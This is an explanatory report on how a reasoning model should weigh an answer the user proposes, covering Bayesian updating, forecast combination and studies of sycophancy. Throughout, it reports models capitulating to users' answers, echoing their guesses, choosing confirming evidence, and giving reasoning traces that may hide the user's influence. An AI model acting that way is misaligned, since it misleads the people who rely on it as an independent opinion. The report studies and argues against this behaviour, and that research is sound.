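# How a reasoning model should weigh an answer the user proposes

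## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People often include their own answer when they ask an AI model a question. Suppose a student types this multiple-choice problem into a chatbot: "A bag holds three red balls and two blue ones. If you draw two balls without putting the first one back, what is the chance that both are red? (A) 3/10, (B) 9/25, (C) 2/5 or (D) 3/5." Under the choices the student adds, "I think it's B."

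The right answer is A. The first ball is red with probability 3/5. If it is red, two of the remaining four balls are red, so the probability of drawing two reds is 3/5 × 2/4, or 3/10. The student's answer of 9/25 is 3/5 × 3/5, which would be right if the first ball were put back in the bag before the second draw.

There are three main views of what the model should do with the student's last sentence. The first is that it should count B as evidence. The student has presumably thought about the problem, and people who do so choose correctly more often than chance, so the model should give B a higher probability than it had before the student proposed it. The second is that the model should work out its own answer before considering B, then compare the two. The third is that the sentence mainly shows that the student wants B checked. Replying with only "A" would then be correct but poor, because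 the student still wouldn't know where 9/25 came from.

### Why the model cannot look at B later

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each new token from the ones before it. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it replies. The text of that chain is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI (2025) describes the input as a conversation, meaning a list of messages, in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Some models generate a hidden message to reason through the problem before the final answer, and users see at most a summary of that message.

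The student's whole message is in the input before the trace begins, so the model computes every word of its reasoning from tokens that include "I think it's B". A person sitting an exam can cover a neighbour's answer while working out their own, but a model can't do the equivalent within a single reply. It can leave B unmentioned until the last line of the trace, and a developer can instruct it to do so, but B may still influence the reasoning.

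The sure remedy is to keep the student's answer out of the input at first. A program could cut "I think it's B" from the message, send the model only the question, and add the student's answer back after the model has given its own. This is blinding, as in clinical trials. Without it, "work the problem first" describes how the trace reads, but researchers have to test whether it also describes how the model got its answer.

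### Warranted updates and capitulation

The proposed answer is the answer or hypothesis that the user states in the prompt before the model begins to reason, here B. The independent answer is the one the model gives to the same question when the proposed answer is not in its input. The independent answer can still be wrong, since a model that habitually fails to account for whether the balls go back will arrive at 9/25 on its own.

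Let *p*₀ be the probability the model gives B when it sees only the question, *p*₁ the probability it gives B once the student's sentence is added, and *p*\* the probability that the sentence justifies. The move from *p*₀ to *p*\* is a warranted update, a change of answer or confidence that the user's information supports. If *p*₁ is higher than *p*\*, the difference is capitulation. For example, if a model starts at 10% for B, the sentence justifies 20%, and the model ends at 60%, then 10 percentage points of the increase are a warranted update and the other 40 are capitulation.

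Whether a change of answer is warranted depends on the information available to the model at the time. A model that raises its probability for B from 10% to 60% on a stranger's bare word has capitulated, even if B later turns out to be right. But even a complete change of answer can be fully warranted. If the student had written "I think it's B, because our teacher said the first ball goes back in", the model would have new information about the problem itself and ought to switch. A model can also fail by keeping its own answer when the user has given it good reason to change it.

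*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) credits Atwell and colleagues with a closely related definition from 2025. They defined sycophancy as the extent to which a model shifts towards a user's position more than a Bayesian-rational agent would, meaning one that revises its probabilities by the rules of probability. Unlike earlier definitions, this one works where nobody knows the right answer. But as Ye and colleagues point out, someone must decide what the rational baseline is. An experimenter can measure *p*₀ and *p*₁ by running the model with and without the student's sentence, but can't measure *p*\* this way, and much of the argument between the three views is about its size.

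### What researchers mean by sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Capitulation on factual questions is one form of it, but researchers use the word for many other behaviours too. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers from 2023 to 2026 and classified the behaviours in them in two ways. The first is whether the model's output concerns the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or the user as a person (abilities and character, or feelings). The second is whether the behaviour is explicit, such as open agreement or praise, or implicit, conveyed through framing, omission or tone. The table gives the number of papers in each cell; a paper can count in several.

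| | Verifiable position | Subjective position | Personal traits | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The ball problem belongs in the leftmost column. If the model replies "B", it gives the student's wrong answer instead of the correct one, which is the most studied behaviour. If it explains how to draw balls with replacement but never points out that this problem has no replacement, it leaves the error uncorrected, which is the implicit version. Ye and colleagues also place the effect of leading questions in the implicit cell.

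Much of the research on factual sycophancy concerns pushback, where the model answers, the user objects, and the model gives way. When the user proposes an answer before the model has given one, the model has no stated answer to abandon, so an observer who sees only that conversation cannot tell whether the proposal had any effect. To find out, the observer has to ask the same question again without the proposed answer, which experimenters call the neutral condition.

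The taxonomy also differs from the definition of capitulation above in what it counts as a fault. In the explicit, verifiable cell, the fault is ending up wrong. The accompanying survey likewise scores a change from an incorrect to a correct position after pushback as the opposite of sycophancy. By that standard, a model does well when it adopts a right answer merely because the user asserted it, even though, judged by what it could have known, it may have capitulated and been lucky.

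Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written papers in the review, and asked them to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these researchers, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, and 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is its primary cause. They disagreed more about particular behaviours. The average ratings were very stable (a reliability of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of a single rater was 0.18, so one expert's ratings are a poor guide to another's. The behaviour with the highest average rating was changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference conveyed through tone averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

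Because "sycophancy" is used loosely, a claim that a model has become "less sycophantic" means little until one knows which behaviour its developers measured. On two benchmarks for sycophancy, Google's Gemini got opposite results. It ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether a model validates people and accepts their framing when they ask for personal advice. These results may both be correct, since the benchmarks test different behaviours.

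This report does not cover flattery or emotional validation. A model that tells the student "great question, probability is hard" and then answers A with a clear explanation has not capitulated, while one that answers B may well have, however dry its tone. Some evidence suggests that this distinction is more than a matter of definition. Ye and colleagues cite work by Vennemeyer and others, who found that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise have separable representations inside models and that researchers can turn one up or down without the other.

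### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules on the subject. OpenAI wrote in the May 2024 Model Spec that the assistant "shouldn't just say 'yes' to everything", and in February 2025 it added a section on sycophancy saying that the assistant "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" leaves room for other reasons, so a model can move a little towards B because the student's belief is some evidence for B without breaking this rule.

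OpenAI revised the Spec twice in the second half of 2026. The August revision, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and dropped guidance for models that predate reasoning. The clarification bears on leading questions, since a student who asks "why is it B?" assumes B is correct when that is still in doubt. In October OpenAI rebuilt the Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new text the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. That request has to be explicit, because the model should not adopt a viewpoint based on a guess about the user's preferences, as 林 (2026) explains in *OpenAI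 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*. A student who says "I think it's B" states a belief without asking the model to take a side, so on a natural reading the model should still approach the question objectively.

The same revision offers some support for the third view. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend. OpenAI also sets limits, warning equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so teach little about difficult cases. As Constantin notes, OpenAI concedes that its models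 "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instead places the instruction to "avoid being sycophantic" with concern for the user's wellbeing, alongside warnings about flattery, manipulation and isolation. Its honesty requirements are in a separate list, with no explicit link to sycophancy. In Ye and colleagues' reading, OpenAI treats sycophancy as a failure in a source of accurate information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in a trusted companion. Anthropic's published measurements have the same emphasis. They cover about 38,000 conversations in which people sought personal guidance, where there is seldom a known correct answer to check against. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, in 25% of those about relationships, and in 18% of those where the user pushed back.

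The published rules give little help on the two points that matter most for the student's B. Ye and colleagues collect what both companies have written about sycophancy, and none of the passages they quote assigns a weight to a user's answer or tells the model to solve the problem before considering that answer. Their collection is not exhaustive, and it predates OpenAI's two later revisions. The October passages on intent and approval that Mowshowitz quotes do not settle either point. Both companies have written mainly against a motive, agreement for its own sake, and all three views are compatible with that prohibition.

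### Where the three views divide

The views lead to almost the same reply on the ball problem, because a reasoning model can compute 3/10 with near certainty and a student's hunch should change its confidence very little. The replies differ more when the model is unsure. Suppose a pharmacist asks about an interaction between two rarely used drugs, and the model on its own would give A a probability of 50% and B 30%. The pharmacist writes, "I think it's B."

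If a proposed answer counts as evidence, B may now be the better answer, and a model that sticks to A to stay independent ignores information. How much B should gain depends on how often pharmacists are right about such things and on whether the pharmacist and the model are prone to the same mistake. If both rely on the same outdated reference work, for example, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

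Those who want the model to work out its own answer first can accept all of this. They worry that the 50% and 30% figures describe a model that has not seen B, whereas the model in the conversation has. If seeing B has already influenced the model's reasoning, and the model then adds weight for the pharmacist's expertise, it counts the same evidence twice. The dispute therefore depends on whether models can reason independently of an answer in their input and, if they cannot, on the drawbacks of hiding it from them.

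The third view concerns the purpose of the reply. A pharmacist who wants the single most probable answer is well served by a model that combines both opinions and reports the result. But a pharmacist who wants a second opinion needs to hear that the model, on its own, leans towards A, and why. The model can no longer provide this if it has folded the pharmacist's view into its estimate without saying so. Either pharmacist might say "I think it's B", so the model has to infer from the rest of the conversation which kind of reply the pharmacist wants, or ask.

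## The view that a proposed answer is evidence

People who propose an answer have usually thought about the question, so they are right more often than chance. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) collected students' responses to 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the students were right 60.5% of the time, even though the sample left out questions that almost all of them got right. A model that ignores a user's "I think it's B" therefore discards evidence that B is correct.

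Philosophers of probability defended the underlying principle long before language models existed. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells an example that the Polish logician Hosiasson published in 1931. A card from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. Then you notice a mark on its back, and you know that only one in five marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both probabilities are correct given the information used to calculate them, but anyone who had seen the mark would bet using 1/5. On the evidence view, the user's B is like the mark, so the model's probabilities should take it into account.

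### The calculation

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, for B against a rival answer A, it is:

odds after the user speaks = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the user is to propose B if B is right than if A is right.

Suppose that a model working alone assigns probabilities of 0.60 to A, 0.25 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to D, and the user proposes B. This user is right 70% of the time and picks each of the three wrong options 10% of the time. The user is therefore seven times as likely to propose B if B is right as if A is right, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7. The odds of B against A were 0.25 to 0.60, or about 0.42 to 1, and multiplying them by 7 makes them about 2.9 to 1.

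Multiplying each option's starting figure by the chance that the user would say B if that option were right gives 0.060 for A, 0.175 for B, 0.010 for C and 0.005 for D. These add up to 0.25, and dividing each by that total gives a probability of 0.70 for B and 0.24 for A. The table repeats the calculation for other users.

| User who says B | Says B if B is right | Says B if A is right | Likelihood ratio | A afterwards | B afterwards |
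|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, errors even | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Right 40% of the time, errors even | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Right 25% of the time, errors even | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Right 70% of the time, B a tempting mistake | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

A user who is right 40% of the time does much better than chance, yet A stays ahead. The proposal still matters, because the model should now be less sure of A than it was. B overtakes A when the likelihood ratio passes 0.60/0.25, or 2.4, which a user with evenly spread errors reaches at an accuracy of about 44%. The answer of someone who is right 25% of the time is worth no more than a guess, and if a user does worse than that, B should fall. (In the first three rows B ends at exactly the user's accuracy, but only because it started at one in four. From a start of 0.05, the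 70% user would bring it to 0.27.)

The last column is *p*\* from the previous section, the probability justified by the user's sentence. If the model raises B from 0.25 to 0.90 because the 70% user proposed it, 45 percentage points of the increase are warranted and 20 are capitulation. If it raises B only to 0.40, it has updated too little.

A model can count a proposed answer as evidence and still disagree with it. On the ball problem, a current model might give A a probability of 0.97 and each other option 0.01. The user who is right 70% of the time then raises B to about 0.07. For B to become as probable as A, the user would have to be right 97% of the time on questions like this one. So the evidence view does not justify telling the student that 9/25 is correct.

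### What a model loses by ignoring the user

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell explains that the evidence lets the agent make the best choice for each thing it might observe, instead of one choice for all cases. This can't do worse on average, because the agent can still make the same choice whatever it observes.

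In the example, a model that ignores the user always answers A and is right 60% of the time. A model that takes account of the 70% user answers A when the user says A or D, B when the user says B, and C when the user says C. It is right 72.5% of the time, more often than the model or the user alone. With the 40% user, A remains the best choice whatever the user says, so accuracy stays at 60%. Under Good's theorem, considering the user's answer cannot lower expected accuracy, provided that the evidence takes no resources to obtain and the model updates correctly.

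Experiments support the idea that a person and a machine can do better together than either does alone. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) multiplied an image classifier's probability for each label by an entry from a table of how often people give each label to each kind of image. On one set of photographs, people were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10%, and the combination 2.85%. On a set of distorted photographs, the figures were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. The gain depends on the classifier's confidence varying from image to image. If both sides gave only a label, a weighted vote between them would always go to the one with more weight, so it could never beat the better of the two. The classifiers are old, but the same calculation applies to a language model with usable probabilities.

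Teaching a model to resist users may also make it less responsive to other sources. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted an answer when the user endorsed it and when a source described as trustworthy did. In half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the endorsed answer was correct. Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. By the usual measure, Opus is much less sycophantic, but it also followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. System prompts warning models about sycophancy lowered both rates, although the prompts mentioned only the user. This doesn't prove that the two effects are inseparable, but measuring only how often a model defers to users may miss a drop in how often it accepts correct answers from trustworthy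 sources.

### Shared error

The first three rows of the table assume that wrong answers are spread evenly, which is seldom true. In the ball problem, many more students will arrive at 9/25 than at 2/5. The last row allows for this. The user is still right 70% of the time but, when A is right, says B 20% of the time instead of 10%. The probability of B then reaches only 0.56. If all of this user's errors on such questions went to B, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2.3 and A would stay narrowly ahead, by 0.49 to 0.47. The model therefore has to account for which mistakes people make as well as how often they make them.

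This matters even more when the question has no listed options. If a user is right 40% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over a thousand wrong answers, they will rarely propose any particular wrong answer, so the likelihood ratio for whatever they propose is over 600. But if half of their errors are the same slip, and the proposed answer is what that slip produces, the ratio is about 1.3.

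The calculation multiplies the model's probabilities by the user's likelihoods, which is valid only if the user's answer and the model's prediction are independent given the right answer. They are not independent when the user and the model are prone to the same mistakes. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independence and that the assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, though they found the dependence fairly weak in the photographs they studied.

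Language models give more reason to worry because they learn from what people write. Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. When these models chose a wrong letter, they picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were no less like the students'. The smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong and matched the students' most common error in 51.6% of them, while the largest got 435 wrong and matched it in 59.3%. The overlap was smaller, at 39% to 44%, when the researchers had the models score the full text of each option instead of its letter. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar likeness in everyday reasoning, where changing a single word could lead both people and newer models into error. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, the responses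 of one recent model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual people's responses as strongly as people's responses correlated with one another.

Suppose the model assigns B a probability of 0.60, A 0.30, and C and D 0.05 each. If the user who is right 70% of the time proposes B, and their errors are independent of the model's, B rises to 0.91. If the user also says B half the time on questions where the model wrongly favours B, then B rises only to 0.68. If the pharmacist of the previous section and the model both rely on the same outdated reference work, the pharmacist would have said B whether or not it was correct, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and B stays at 0.60.

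Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved a version of this for a model that has already extracted all the information in the question and a user who has seen only the same question. Even if the user is right most of the time, the standard sum makes the model's probabilities worse, because it counts the same information twice and comes out overconfident. They tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions, with simulated people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, the combination was best with the best-calibrated classifier, the one whose confidence most closely matched its accuracy. When the simulated person saw only the photograph, as the classifier did, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier.

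A model should consider what information a user has, as well as the user's track record. A pharmacist who has the patient's chart open may know something that isn't in the prompt, so an unexplained "I think it's B" from them is stronger evidence than the same words from an equally accurate pharmacist who has only read the question.

### Weighing two numbers

Users also propose numbers, such as a cost or a travel time. Suppose that neither the model's estimate nor the user's is too high or too low on average. Let *s_m* and *s_u* be the spreads (standard deviations) of their errors, and *r* the correlation between those errors. If the model puts weight *w* on the user's estimate and 1 − *w* on its own, the variance of the combined error is *w*²*s_u*² + (1 − *w*)²*s_m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r·s_m·s_u*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

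*w* = (*s_m*² − *r·s_m·s_u*) / (*s_m*² + *s_u*² − 2*r·s_m·s_u*)

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits the method to Bates and Granger in 1969, and the university lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* give the full derivation.

In this example, the model's errors have a spread of 10 minutes and the user's have a spread of 20. If the errors are unrelated, the user's estimate deserves a weight of 0.2. When the model estimates 100 minutes and the user 130, the best combined estimate is 106, and its error spread is 8.9 instead of the model's 10. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weight is zero, so the model should keep its own estimate even though the user's is informative. At a correlation of 0.8, the weight is −1/3 and the best estimate is 90, which is farther from the user's estimate than the model's own is. This happens because, with so strong a correlation, the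 user's error is largely a magnified version of the model's, so a user estimate above the model's suggests that the model's is too high as well.

When the model's and the user's answers are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half whatever the correlation between their errors, but the benefit of averaging shrinks quickly as that correlation rises. Averaging halves the error variance if the errors are independent, but cuts it by only a tenth if they correlate at 0.8. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* finds that positive dependence can seriously reduce the value of extra sources. A student who reports that thirty classmates got the same result therefore adds less evidence than it seems. If thirty equally good estimates have errors that correlate at 0.5, their average is no better than the average of two independent ones.

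Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, conclude that people should always give another estimate some weight if the errors are independent and the estimate's error variance is finite. They also examined what happens when people misjudge the adviser. In the example where the model's error spread is 10 and the user's is 20, giving the user's answer any weight between 0 and 0.4 is better than ignoring it. But weighting the two answers equally gives an error spread of 11.2, which is worse than the model's own 10. A simple average helps only if the user's error variance is less than three times the model's.

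### Assertions, reasons and answers the model can check

So far the user has only asserted B. An assertion is evidence because people tend to have reasons for what they believe, and better reasons for true things than for false ones. The model can't see those reasons, so it has to weigh the assertion by how reliable the user is.

Once the user states a reason, the model can assess it directly. If the student writes "I think it's B, because 3/5 × 3/5 is 9/25", the model can detect that the second factor doesn't account for the missing ball. That error would have led the student to B whether or not B was right, so the explanation makes the student's answer weaker evidence than a bare assertion would have been. A good reason has the opposite effect and can justify a complete change of answer, even when it comes from someone who is usually wrong.

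When the model fully understands an argument, knowing who made it usually adds little. But an experienced pharmacist may have considered objections that the message leaves out, and some steps in an argument take years of practice to judge. A reason may also depend on a fact that the model has to take on trust. If a student writes "our teacher said the first ball goes back in", the model can see that B follows, but it can't check what the teacher said.

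When an answer is easy to check, the user's reliability hardly matters. In *A Tale of Two Sieves* (1996), Pomerance recalls a high-school contest that gave students five minutes to factor 8051. He spent too long looking for a clever method and missed the problem. The trick is to write 8051 as 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Anyone given those two numbers can confirm them with one multiplication. If a user proposes 83 × 97, the model should multiply and accept the result, whether the user is a professor or just guessed. Even if the model gives the user's word no weight, the proposal is useful because the model might not have found those factors itself.

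Checking isn't always this easy. If the user had said that 8051 is prime, the claim would have given the model no single multiplication to check, and someone dividing by each prime in turn would have reached the twenty-third, 83, before finding the claim false. Checking 9/25 in the ball problem means solving the problem. The user's reliability matters most where checking would take too much work or the model can't check at all, as with the pharmacist's rare drugs.

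### What the model doesn't know about the user

In practice the model has to guess how often the user is right, and a wrong guess can reduce its accuracy. Suppose the user is right only 40% of the time but the model assumes 70%. It will switch to B or C whenever the user proposes either one, and its accuracy will fall from 60% to 50%. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it applies only to an agent that updates correctly.

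But uncertainty about the user is a reason to give the answer moderate weight, not necessarily none. If half of all users are right 70% of the time and half are right 40% of the time, the model should treat a stranger as right 55% of the time. B then rises to 0.55 and A falls to 0.36. Across all users, a model that follows this rule is right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% if it ignored their answers. With the weaker half, it is right 58% of the time, slightly worse than if it ignored them, so any clue to which half a user belongs to is useful, most obviously stated expertise. When clues are few, the model should stay near the average for similar users. Forecasters have learned to be wary of fine-tuned weights. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* notes that equal weights have been more successful than weights estimated from past errors.

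A user's average accuracy can also hide large differences between kinds of question. If a user is right 90% of the time when recalling facts and 50% of the time when doing calculations, their accuracy over an even mix of the two is 70%. In the example, B should get a probability of 0.90 if the question is about a fact and 0.50 if it is a calculation. A model can't recover this difference from a single "B" and the user's overall error rate, which is part of what Nalisnick and colleagues prove about such sums.

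Models respond to a source's stated reliability. Shapira and colleagues added lines to their prompts giving the percentage of previous questions that a source had answered correctly, and the models followed the source more often as the percentage rose. This change is in the right direction, but it could still be much too large. Checking that requires comparing its size with a Bayesian baseline.

People also choose when to volunteer an answer. The students in Liu and colleagues' data were answering test questions, whereas someone who types "I think it's B, is that right?" has chosen to ask and to mention B. People who are certain often don't ask. Suppose the 70% user mentions all of their wrong answers but only half of their right ones, because they feel no need to check the rest. The likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 3.5, and the probability of B is 0.54 instead of 0.70. If the user instead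 mentions every right answer but holds back half of the wrong ones out of embarrassment, the ratio is 14 and the probability is 0.82. Test scores don't show which of these patterns applies. Some users may not believe B and may only want to see whether the model will agree.

The most serious difficulty is that a model in an ordinary conversation has already seen B, so it may not have the uninfluenced 0.25 that the calculation starts with. Suppose that reading "I think it's B" has led the model, while working the problem, to put B at 0.50 and A at 0.40. If it treats these as the probabilities it would have reached on its own and then applies the likelihood ratio of 7, B ends at 0.88, when the evidence justified 0.70. Every step after the first would be correct, and the model might not find the error by rereading its reasoning trace, because the trace may never mention the user.

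The concern is real, since Shapira and colleagues found that adding a claim to the prompt often moved models away from answers they had got right in the neutral condition. A developer could hide the user's answer until the model has given its own estimate, then adjust that estimate to account for the user's answer. So even someone convinced that the user's answer is evidence has a reason to keep it from the model at first.

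## The view that the model should work independently first

People who ask a model to check an answer usually treat the reply as a second opinion and add it to what they already believed. If their own guess shaped the reply, they count some of the same evidence twice, as a model can also do. This is the main argument for having the model reach its own answer before it considers the user's, and then compare the two.

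### How an echo misleads the user

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a user who is 60% sure of B proposes it to a model. The user assumes that the model works independently and is right 80% of the time. Such a model would be four times as likely to answer B if B is right as if A is right. So when the model answers B, the user multiplies odds of 1.5 to 1 by four, gets 6 to 1, and becomes 86% sure. But if the model repeats whatever users propose, it would have answered B whether A or B was right. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the user should still be only 60% sure.

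A real model echoes its users only some of the time. The middle row of the table describes a model that echoes on half of such questions and works independently on the rest. The last three columns assume that the user knows how often the model echoes and weighs its reply correctly.

| The model | Says B if B is right | Says B if A is right | User's confidence in B after "B" | After "A" | How often the user ends up right |
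|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently | 0.80 | 0.20 | 86% | 27% | 80% |
| Echoes half the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 69% | 27% | 70% |
| Always echoes | 1 | 1 | 60% | – | 60% |

In the middle row, disagreement is as informative as it would be without echoing, because this model says A only when it isn't echoing. Agreement is much less informative. Even a user who knows exactly how often the model echoes loses half of the benefit of asking, because discounting the reply avoids false confidence but can't recover the opinion that the echo replaced.

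### When the model chooses the evidence

A model's reply often includes examples and facts as well as a verdict, and the user's guess can influence which ones it picks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who has some initial data *d*₀ and tells a chatbot one hypothesis, *h*\*, in the hope of getting more evidence. An unbiased chatbot would draw the next piece of evidence, *d*₁, from the world, whatever *h*\* was, and over many rounds the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws *d*₁ from the evidence one would expect if *h*\* were true. The user takes it for a fair sample and applies Bayes' rule. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses the user might name and the evidence that might follow,

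average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

In other words, the user's beliefs don't change on average. This is because the proof assumes that the user names each hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, so each kind of evidence turns up exactly as often as the user expected.

Individual users' confidence does change, though. Suppose a fair example would favour B 80% of the time if B is right and 20% of the time if A is right. The user who is 60% sure of B names B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4, and the chatbot makes up an example as if the named answer were right. The example favours B 56% of the time, which raises the user's confidence in B to 86%, and favours A 44% of the time, which lowers it to 27%. The average is still 60%. But users who named B end at 74% on average, and if the chatbot keeps supplying examples to suit B, they will become almost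 certain of it. People who always name the answer they favour would fare worse than the theorem suggests, because their average confidence would rise as well.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural guess is narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence, and the experimenters varied how the chatbot chose it.

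| The next sequence | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Even numbers that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group, whose chatbot had instructions to be agreeable, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The default chatbot was no more helpful than one told to confirm people's guesses, and participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. Sequences chosen to break the participant's rule also depended on the guess, and led to the answer only half as often as random ones. This suggests that a model's contribution has to be independent of the user's guess to be a good second opinion, and that arguing with everyone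 isn't enough.

The difference between the confirming and disconfirming groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), but the difference between the default and random groups is very unlikely to be (*p* < 0.001). The puzzle was abstract, and participants had nothing at stake. The chatbot also gave examples rather than answers, so the experiment supports the double-counting argument only by analogy.

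Warning users that the model may be echoing them only partly protects them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 100-round conversations between a perfectly rational user and a chatbot that, in a fixed share of rounds, chose its reply to support what the user had just said. They counted how often the user became 99% sure of something false. This happened much less often to users who suspected the chatbot and estimated its bias as they went than to trusting users. But when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, it still happened to suspicious users more often than to users of an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the bias was easy to detect. A chatbot limited to true facts misled suspicious users more often than one that could invent facts, probably because a biased selection of truths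 is harder to notice.

### Who should combine the two opinions

The user can be misled even if the model makes no mistake. In the example from the previous section, the model working alone gave A a probability of 0.60 and B 0.25. After hearing B from a user who is right 70% of the time, it correctly moved to 0.70 for B and 0.24 for A. Suppose it now replies, "B, with 70% confidence." The user, who was already 70% sure of B, takes the reply for an independent opinion and combines the two by the same rule. Because the model and the user have both counted the user's opinion, the user ends up 94% sure of B when the evidence justifies only 70%.

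If the reply had given the model's original figures, the user could have combined them with their own view once and reached 70%. Either the model or the user should combine the two opinions, but not both. The model is usually better at the arithmetic, but it has to guess how reliable the user is and what the user has already looked at. A pharmacist who proposes B knows whether it came from the patient's chart or from a vague memory, and can give it the right weight. A student who doesn't know how often the model is right about probability may do better to let the model weigh the two opinions.

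The model can report its independent answer separately and let the user choose which estimate to use. It could write that, from the question alone, it would put A at 60% and B, the user's answer, at 25%, but that it would raise B to 70% if the user is usually right about such things. A user who wants one answer can use the adjusted estimate, while someone who wants a second opinion can use the independent one.

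Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried a similar layout with 70 doctors and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, then produced a table listing each diagnosis, whether it came from the doctor, the AI or both, and the evidence for and against it. Doctors who consulted the AI after writing down their own answers scored 82%, those who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who used conventional resources scored 75%. The trial didn't compare the table with a reply that merged the two opinions, so it shows that the layout is workable but not that it is better.

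### Whether an instruction is enough

A separate report is useful only if the model's own answer is independent. The simplest way to get an independent answer is to ask for one, as Everett and colleagues did in their trial. The preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, quotes the system prompt, which told the model to analyse the case "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". To check whether the instruction worked, the researchers took 58 cases and counted how often the model's supposedly independent list contained all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of cases when the model hadn't received the doctor's answers, and in 48% when it had. The sample was small and the researchers planned the check only after noticing something odd in the transcripts, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

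GPT-4 is an old model that doesn't reason before it replies. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, repeated the exercise with 61 published cases and eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Several models ran at more than one level of reasoning, for 21 versions in all. The prompt told each model to conduct its own analysis. When the prompt also contained an expert's list of diagnoses, the share of replies with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. Even the least affected version, a Gemini 3 Pro, included about 11 percentage points more of the expert's diagnoses than it did without the list.

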